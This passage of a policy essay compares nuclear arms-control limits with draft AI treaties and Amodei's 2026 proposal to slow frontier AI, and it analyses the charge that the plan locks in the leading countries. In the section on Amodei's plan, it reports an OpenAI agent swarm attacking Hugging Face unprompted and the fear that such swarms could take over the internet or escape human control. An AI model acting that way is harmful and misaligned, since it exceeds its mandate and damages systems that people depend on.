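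Cuts by the leader reduce the inequality without letting anyone build more. The United States and Russia still hold nearly nine-tenths of all warheads, so they could cut deeply and remain well ahead. Further cuts would depend on the late entrant's own programme. If both fell to 1,000 warheads while China kept building from 600, China could soon catch up, and neither would agree to go that low without a Chinese limit. China has refused to discuss one until they come down to its level. A binding order of steps, which Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lacks, could resolve this. The leaders would cut first, and the late entrant's limit would take effect once they reached an agreed number.

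Adding any of these remedies to the NPT would require the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. In 2017, 122 governments avoided that veto by adopting a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It sets a limit of zero for every party, and no state that has nuclear weapons has joined.

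## Equal thresholds and unequal stocks in draft AI treaties

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals and explains why they limit compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and inspectors can find and count compute because it comes from chips with a concentrated supply chain. None of the proposals has become a treaty.

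One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's staff fear that artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if companies built it with present methods. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and measures hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips that cost about $31,000 each in 2025.

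| Subject | Rule in the MIRI draft | Equal or grandfathered |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP on a model | Equal |
| Models that predate the agreement | Owners may keep using them, and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP | Grandfathered |
| Chips | Owners keep them, but inspectors monitor any cluster above 16 H100s | Grandfathered, with no ceiling |
| Machines that make chips | Transfers need the consent of the United States and China | Favours states that already have them |
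| Votes | The United States and China each have a veto | Grandfathered |

### The limit on new training

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same for every party. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first submit the code and data and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

A late entrant could reach this ceiling cheaply. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in 12 days, and the chips would cost about $31 million. A country with a hundred times as many chips could train more models at once but could not legally train a bigger one, so the ceiling removes most of the leader's advantage in the size of new models.

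### What the early holders keep

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft would not require anyone to delete them. Many of these developers have published their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so late entrants could run those models too, and inspectors could not stop them. The inequality comes from the models whose owners keep the weights private, because the draft would give other parties no right of access to them.

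Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that running existing models posed little danger. Like Bovens's defence of early emitters, the argument depends on past use having been harmless, and it weakens with each more capable generation of models. In *The Closing Window* (2026), also from MIRI, Barnett points out that if developers trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, governments would have to monitor its use as well. Deleting the model would not remove the need for monitoring, because no government could prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

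How long the old models stay ahead depends on how fast training methods improve. Barnett reports estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a company used 10²⁶ FLOP on a model before the agreement, a newcomer limited to 10²⁴ would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to match it. That would take about four years at the slowest rate and just over one at the fastest. But the draft would also ban research into better methods for training general-purpose models, and its technical body could lower the limit if methods improved anyway. To the extent that they work, these safeguards would also prolong the old model's lead.

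The draft would also exempt models that exist when the agreement takes effect, which gives a company that expects a treaty a reason to finish its largest training run first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented such a rush by backdating its cutoff. Barnett warns that governments may stockpile chips before a ban.

A model halfway through training on that day poses the same problem as a half-built battleship. The draft counts all training of "an AI created before this Agreement" as further training, so an unfinished model could probably receive only another 10²³ FLOP unless negotiators wrote a special rule for it.

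Each party would have 120 days to place its larger clusters in declared facilities. Owners could keep running old models there, and the treaty would not cap a party's total number of chips. Its governing council could limit the world's annual chip production to a level meant to allow replacements and modest growth. Military and intelligence data centres could get less intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment might hurt the agreement if states saw it as unfair.

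Parties could usually buy chips from one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of machines for making them. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Their draft would also restrict research into faster chips and better ways of manufacturing them. The restriction would be formally equal, but it would hold states at unequal levels of skill. China's emerging industry makes some notable AI chips, while the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones. The United States could veto China's purchases of foreign machines while the research rules slowed China's development of substitutes.

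### Two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any decision, and each could veto the technical body's actions. An amendment would take effect once both agreed on it, so they could impose amendments as well as block them, whereas the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty can only block them. Other parties could suggest changes, but the council could ignore them.

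A party could request a challenge inspection at a suspected site, but the inspection would also need the council's consensus. As the draft is worded, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each would still watch the other with its own satellites and intelligence services, and would receive everything the technical body learned.

Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of existing power. They argue that no agreement could work without these two countries and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave room for more members and expect states with strong militaries or economies to join only if it suits them. The arrangement gives China equal rank with the United States, although Chinese companies own far fewer chips. Japan never obtained equal rank in the naval treaties. For every other country, the council repeats the two-class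 division that India rejected in 1968.

### The naval precedent and the American lead

Scher and colleagues propose a compute limit lower than what developers had already used on many models. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, but they add that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a measure, not that it will work.

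The comparison holds for the height of the limit but not for much else, since the MIRI draft sets an equal ceiling and does not require anything to be destroyed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, another of the draft's precedents, is closer. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the same limit on new underground nuclear tests, a yield of 150 kilotons, and each side kept the larger warheads it already had.

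Scher and colleagues list as a drawback that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead at about seven months. If these figures are right, the United States would give up a lead of less than a year, although it might have extended that lead without a treaty.

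The United States would also keep some of its lead, because its companies would keep their private models and most of their hardware. But it would lose the ability to use that hardware to train larger models, and China would lose the same ability at the same time. An American official who expects the lead to grow would see this as a greater loss than one who expects it to vanish anyway.

### Where other drafts set the ceiling

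Other proposals set very different limits. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in less than a day. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more recent proposals, four of which have specific limits. The table adds a draft by Tolga Bilge that Scholefield and colleagues describe. The last column applies MIRI's speed assumptions to a data centre with 100,000 H100s.

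| Proposal | Ban on training above | Special rules above | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² (monitoring) | 3 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none listed | 28 hours |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³ (joint international laboratory only) | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 117 days |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ (licence) | 117 days |

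Whether a ceiling would require smaller training runs depends on the size of the largest existing ones, which companies seldom publish. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. If these were H100s running for three months, they would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is rough because newer chips are faster and training times vary.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require nearly all leading developers to train with less compute than they already have. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ on gpt-oss-120B, so each would have to cut the compute for its next run by a factor of four or five. The largest runs in the range above would shrink by a factor of 80 to 800.

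A ceiling of 10²⁵ would let DeepSeek train a model two and a half times as large as R1, but it would require the developers of the largest models to cut back by a factor of 8 to 80. It would fall between the two countries' current levels, as the Vladivostok total fell between American and Soviet forces.

The speed limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues would constrain the largest developers well before their ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP did, though the ceiling appears to leave everyone room to grow. They limit computing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, about the speed of 10,000 H100s. If that applies to a whole cluster, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years, and a three-month run could not exceed about 8 × 10²⁵. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow about 8 × 10²⁶ in three months, near the top of the estimated range. His draft would probably have required little or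 no cutback in 2025, though developers would have needed a licence.

A high equal ceiling also helps rich countries more than poor ones. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 117 days, a late entrant would need 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, excluding buildings and electricity. Many countries could afford to use an equal right to train up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

The disadvantage of a low ceiling is that more people can break it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually detect a facility with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A thousand H100s can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, so enforcing MIRI's limit depends heavily on tracking the chips themselves. Under such a treaty, late entrants would have to accept the risk that a rival is cheating in an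 ordinary-looking building.

### Chips under a freeze, a ratio and an equal ceiling

No proposal in the table limits how many chips each country may have, but the inequality would be much larger under such a limit than under training rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China and has traced 15.7 million to particular companies elsewhere. Epoch counts chips by owner rather than by location, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no total for the United States.

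Suppose American owners have 11.2 million chips, ten times as many as Chinese owners. That would be 55 percent of the world's stock. The true share may well be higher, since most of the largest cloud companies are American. The table shows what five rules would do, in millions of chips.

| Rule | American limit | Chinese limit | American headroom | Chinese headroom | Permitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
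| Freeze | 11.20 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 12.32 |
| 5:3 ratio, same total | 7.70 | 4.62 | −3.50 | +3.50 | 12.32 |
| Equal ceilings, same total | 6.16 | 6.16 | −5.04 | +5.04 | 12.32 |
| Equal ceilings at the American level | 11.20 | 11.20 | 0 | +10.08 | 22.40 |
| Equal ceilings at the Chinese level | 1.12 | 1.12 | −10.08 | 0 | 2.24 |

Japan resented the 5:3 naval ratio, but the same ratio applied to AI chips would let China quadruple its stock and make American owners give up almost a third of theirs. Equal ceilings that allowed no new chips would make American owners give up 90 percent, nearly as steep a cut as reducing American warheads to China's 2020 level.

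A freeze would be the easiest rule to agree on for today's stocks, but as in 1972, its effect depends on who is still adding to them. If the United States and China would otherwise double their stocks, a freeze would prevent the United States from adding 11.2 million chips and China from adding 1.12 million. American companies would give up ten times as many new chips as Chinese companies, but they would keep a stock ten times as large.

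Chips also last only a few years, whereas the Washington powers kept a battleship for at least 20. Under a freeze without replacements, both stocks would soon be worthless. A freeze with replacements would renew the inequality every few years, with faster chips each time. Negotiators could avoid part of this problem by counting in H100-equivalents, as MIRI does, because that unit measures speed instead of the number of chips, which makes it closer to throw-weight than to a count of launchers.

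The size of existing chip stocks is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If Epoch's total omits most of these chips, China's stock could be nearly twice the figure in the example. Under a freeze, declaring the smuggled chips would raise China's limit, but hiding them would let China use them for prohibited training.

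### What the drafts offer states that are behind

Parties to the MIRI agreement could buy chips, run existing models and train models for particular uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Non-parties could not normally buy chips or chip-making machines from parties, and a non-party that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, air strikes. Part of the reason to join is therefore to avoid these restrictions and penalties.

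The offer is weaker than Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the MIRI text includes no duty to share the technology. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources so that countries could benefit from AI without their own programmes, but do not say who would pay or how much each country would receive.

Other proposals would give late entrants a share in an international laboratory. Bilge would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil proposed a similar consortium for models above 10²⁴. Such a laboratory could end the contest over national limits at the frontier, because no state would train these models alone. How much a poorer member gained would depend on its vote in the laboratory and its access to the results. If the two leading states kept their vetoes there, they would still have unequal power through their control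 of the laboratory.

### How long the inequality lasts

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, and expert consensus that the methods work. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even if other parties thought the conditions had been met.

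A party leaving the MIRI agreement would also have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them unusable. Japan kept its fleet when it ended the Washington Treaty. A late entrant would therefore have much less power than Japan had to demand better terms by threatening to leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing or ending an agreement that caps training compute. He judges each by whether it tracks the real level of risk, is easy to verify, leaves governments some control and has worked in earlier treaties. He considers tracking the real level of risk the most important.

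A fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedent, but it may end while the danger remains, and it gives late entrants the most leverage. A requirement for progress in safety research would track the danger better but may favour the leaders. For example, Finke discusses requiring a model above a certain level of ability whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Companies with powerful grandfathered models would be best placed to attempt this, so they might largely determine when the limits end.

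Finke also considers ending the limits after a period without AI accidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. If the limits instead ended when a global AI project was created, a state whose membership was essential could keep them in force by refusing to join.

He recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A late entrant could not be sure of catching up, but it would have a date on which to bargain. Finke suggests that if unanimity proved too difficult, the consent of a smaller group of signatories might be enough. States outside that group would lose the leverage the fixed term was meant to give them.

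Finke's withdrawal clause would do more for the leaders. It allows a party to leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chooses the notice period by considering a state outside the agreement that was far behind and then acquires enough chips to train at the limit. The notice should be short enough for the signatories to stay ahead of that state, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Finke would omit the clause if no outside state could catch up, partly because of the Washington Treaty's relative success. But Japan ended that treaty as soon as its terms allowed.

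Finke expects the parties to raise the limit in steps. A 12-day run takes about 1,000 H100s at 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 at 10²⁵, and 100,000 at 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase would restore some of the advantage of owning more chips, which the low ceiling had removed. If the agreement had not limited chips during those five years, the companies that had bought the most could start the largest runs as soon as the rules allowed them.

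## Whether an AI slowdown would lock in the leaders

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies furthest ahead in AI. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Critics in China and in the American industry replied that a slowdown on his terms would keep the leaders in front.

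### Amodei's plan and the American lead

Amodei gave two reasons. First, since roughly the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He feared that people would lose the ability to understand and control the resulting systems. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

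Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators, with much the same access as employees, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei did not want anyone to stop training models, but he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

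A leader that slows down would normally lose some of its lead, which Amodei wanted to avoid. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible" is a key part of the plan. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on chip smuggling, and to prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. American companies would therefore accept a limit on their speed that they had helped negotiate, while Washington limited Chinese companies' computing power without their agreement.

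Anthropic argued for a limit on China in May, four months before it asked for a limit on itself. It wrote in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. It described two possible futures. In one, American models are that far ahead in 2028, the lead is growing, and China gets comparable models only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, and the Chinese government uses them for repression and cyberattacks. Anthropic wrote that tighter controls would "lower China's compute ceiling", so it was asking for a ceiling on only one party.

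Anthropic's safety argument was that when rivals are close, companies test less before release and governments hesitate to regulate. It also claimed that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. The history of SALT gives that claim mixed support. By Kissinger's account, the American missile defence programme gave the United States the bargaining power to win the 1972 freeze, but the American lead in warheads was also the main Soviet reason for refusing equal limits, which would have preserved that lead.

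### China's objection to the terms

The Chinese government's newspapers replied within days. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* describes a 14 September editorial in the state-owned China Daily. The editorial dismissed the statements by Amodei and his backers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the three companies to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It said the Americans were turning to software because curbs on chips had failed to stop China from building competitive models. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

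On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI and called for vigilance about whether the technology's speed might exceed human control. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was the same danger. China Daily also called for China and the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone. China was therefore objecting to its exclusion and to the attempt to preserve an American lead, not to the idea that rapid progress is dangerous. Japan took a similar position in 1934, when it accepted the idea of naval limits but refused a lower limit than Britain and the United States had.

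A call for vigilance does not show that China would slow down on better terms. It commits nobody to anything, and a country short of chips has reason to praise cooperation whatever it intends. An offer to relax the chip controls in return for limits on training in both countries would be a much better test, but Amodei's plan rules that out.

His plan for China had four levels, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The ban would not change either country's rank in AI, so the Chinese objection hardly applies to it. The objection applies strongly to a pause, or to a speed limit on self-improvement, if the chip controls stay in place. The two governments took a small step in September, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

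Amodei used SALT as his model for the speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided this difficulty by banning only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. A speed limit would need inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic can invite evaluators into its offices, but China would have to admit them while it was still behind in AI.

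The New Indian Express also draws on a game-theory paper from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players in a race, and the result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. There are four possible situations:

- Both players pause.
- Both race.
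- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses, and the player behind uses the opportunity to sprint.

The article places Amodei's plan in the last situation, because he expects China to sprint and wants export controls to stop it from succeeding. In the model, the trailing player stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage doesn't make it more afraid.

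This is a fair criticism of chip controls as a way to persuade China, but Amodei wants them so that the United States can safely slow down even if China does not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* supports him on this point. It concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with an American lead than many people think, so the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China. This may reassure readers in Washington, but it also confirms the Chinese complaint, since it means China would probably stay behind.

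President Trump rejected the slowdown and kept the export controls on the most advanced chips. He allowed some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chips with a 25 percent surcharge, but an American official told Congress that the quantity was trivial, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. So in September, China faced most of the chip limits Amodei wanted, while American companies faced no binding limit on their speed.

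### The charge of a cartel

Critics at home made a similar accusation about companies. Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly all save money, and customers have no alternative. That is why Amodei's plan would need an antitrust waiver. The New Indian Express cites George Stigler's theory that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry set its own pace, and above all to letting Amodei do it, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about regulation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that regulating companies with large legal teams would let the incumbents write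 the rules and shut out newcomers. He added that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI.

The reply is that the proposed duties would reach only the largest developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that frontier developers test their models, publish a summary of the results and regular reports on risk, and engage an independent evaluator. How well this answers the critics depends on which developers a law would cover. It could, for example, cover only those that both used more than 10²⁵ FLOP on a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

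A start-up could then rent enough chips to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and still be exempt, because its revenue and research budget would be too small. Such thresholds would largely answer the charge that the paperwork would shut out newcomers. They would do less to answer Le Pogam's charge about who writes the rules, since a newcomer would cross them just as it became a serious competitor.

How much that matters depends on the rule. Reporting duties would hardly change any company's rank, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. A common limit on speed matters more, because it could prevent a fast-growing company from overtaking a slower leader.

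Google and Anthropic did not look much like a cartel that autumn. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's essay. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic meanwhile put off training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google had probably trained most of these models before Anthropic's delay began, so it may not have been taking advantage of the delay. But a company that slows down alone can't count on its rivals to follow.

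### A waiting period for new models

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed five principles for legislation. Three concerned risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The other two were a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

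Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. People could study the model during the wait. Amodei wanted Congress to require the wait and a qualified agency to have the power to extend it. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety research.

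A wait costs a company less than its full length, because researchers can go on using older models in the meantime. If W is the length of the wait, then roughly:

time lost = W × (1 − research speed with older models ÷ research speed with the new model)

METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose that Anthropic works at a speed of 2 with its existing models, compared with 1 for people working without AI. If a new model would raise the speed to 2.5, waiting 60 to 90 days before using it would set Anthropic back 12 to 18 days. If the new model would raise the speed to 4, the same wait would set Anthropic back 30 to 45 days. The speeds of 2.5 and 4 are illustrative, but they show that the setback is largest when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when Amodei most wants people to have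 time.

Whether the wait helps or hurts the companies behind depends on which companies have to wait. Anthropic's own rule covers only a new model that, in Freedom Bunker's words, "advances the frontier". A law with the same scope would work like an equal ceiling at the leader's level, because the wait would not apply to a follower until it caught up. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and the leader trains two new frontier models a year. If the leader lost 12 to 18 days per model, the wait alone would close the gap in about six to nine years. At 30 to 45 days per model, it would take about two and a half to three and a half years.

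| Whom the wait binds | American companies behind the leaders | Chinese companies | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that advance the frontier, under American law | Free until they catch up | Free | Both groups gain on the leaders |
| All large developers, under American law | Bound | Free | The American order changes little, and China gains |
| All large developers in both countries, with export controls | Bound | Bound, and short of chips | The gap between the countries may persist |
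| All large developers in both countries, without export controls | Bound | Bound | China gains as fast as it can add chips |

China's complaint of lock-in therefore fits the third row best. Amodei asked Congress for a wait under American law alone, which would not hold China back. The export controls would hold it back, but they were in force long before anyone proposed a wait. Even in the third row, a uniform wait would probably set the leaders back slightly more than the followers, because the leaders' newest models speed up research the most.

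A rule that applies only at the frontier also needs a way to tell where the frontier is. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure it. A company could claim that its new model was slightly worse than a rival's and start using it immediately. The compute thresholds in the draft treaties are easier to check, but they stay fixed as the frontier advances, so the limits would soon apply to followers too.

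### Measuring the gap

Telling whether a slowdown locks in the leaders requires tracking how far behind the others are before and after it begins. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

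Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Hindustan Times, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, which sounds much smaller. The two kinds of figure are compatible because a small difference in test scores can take months to close, particularly on tests where the best models already do well.

China's lag does not seem to be closing quickly. Many people thought China had caught up in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at a claimed training cost of $6 million. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours still puts China about six months behind. A lag that stays the same for two years could itself count as lock-in, and this one occurred without any slowdown.

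ChinaTalk explains the lag as the result of an American lead in computing power, partly offset by distillation, in which Chinese companies imitate American models. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation recovers about six and a half months for China. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of the compute advantage is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, which gives a rough way to estimate the effect of other ratios.

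| American compute advantage | Lead if Chinese companies could not distil | Lead if distillation still wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 16 months | 10 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 10 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none |

If both countries halve the compute they use for training, the ratio stays at 16 and the lead does not change. If only the United States does, the lead shrinks by about three months on this calculation, but probably by less in practice, because a company has less to learn from a rival that is only slightly ahead. The table also leaves out other ways followers save money, such as buying training data months later at a fraction of the price.

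By this arithmetic, ending distillation would be enough to reach the lower end of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wanted to lock in. Reaching the upper end would take either about 170 times as much computing power as China has or a lead that reinforces itself. Anthropic expects the lead to reinforce itself, with companies that have more compute finding better methods and using their best models to build better ones. But a speed limit on self-improvement would slow that process, so if Amodei's wait worked as he intends, it would make a 24-month lead harder to achieve.

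Distillation may already be getting harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months whether or not American companies slow down, so no one could conclude from a growing lag alone that a slowdown had caused it.

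Release dates can also distort the measured lag. Epoch dates a model from the day the public can use it, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lag. If an American company held its models back for six months longer than before while Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the measured lag would fall from seven months to one, even though the American company had the better model all along. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes this a practical problem. Embedded evaluators could help by recording when a company first had each model.

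A slowdown can also lengthen a follower's lag in months without widening the gap in ability. If the leader gains 10 points a year on some test and a follower is 5 points behind, the lag is six months. If both then progress half as fast and stay 5 points apart, the lag becomes a year. The figures would clearly show followers falling behind only if both the lag in months and the difference in scores grew.

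Comparing American and Chinese followers could help separate the causes of a growing lag. American companies behind the leaders can buy all the chips they can afford, while Chinese companies can't. If only the Chinese lag grows, the likely reason is the chip controls or the safeguards against distillation. If the American followers also fall further behind, the cause is more likely to be the slowdown's rules or the leaders' growing use of AI in research. The evidence on American followers is mostly opinion so far. Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's autumn releases are an early reason to doubt that.

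If Chinese companies stop publishing their best models, developers who depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could fall further behind even while China catches up. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so the Chinese lag has been a reasonable stand-in for the open-weight lag. But Anthropic reported in May that Chinese companies seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models private. It is hard to make money from a model that anyone can download, and the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.
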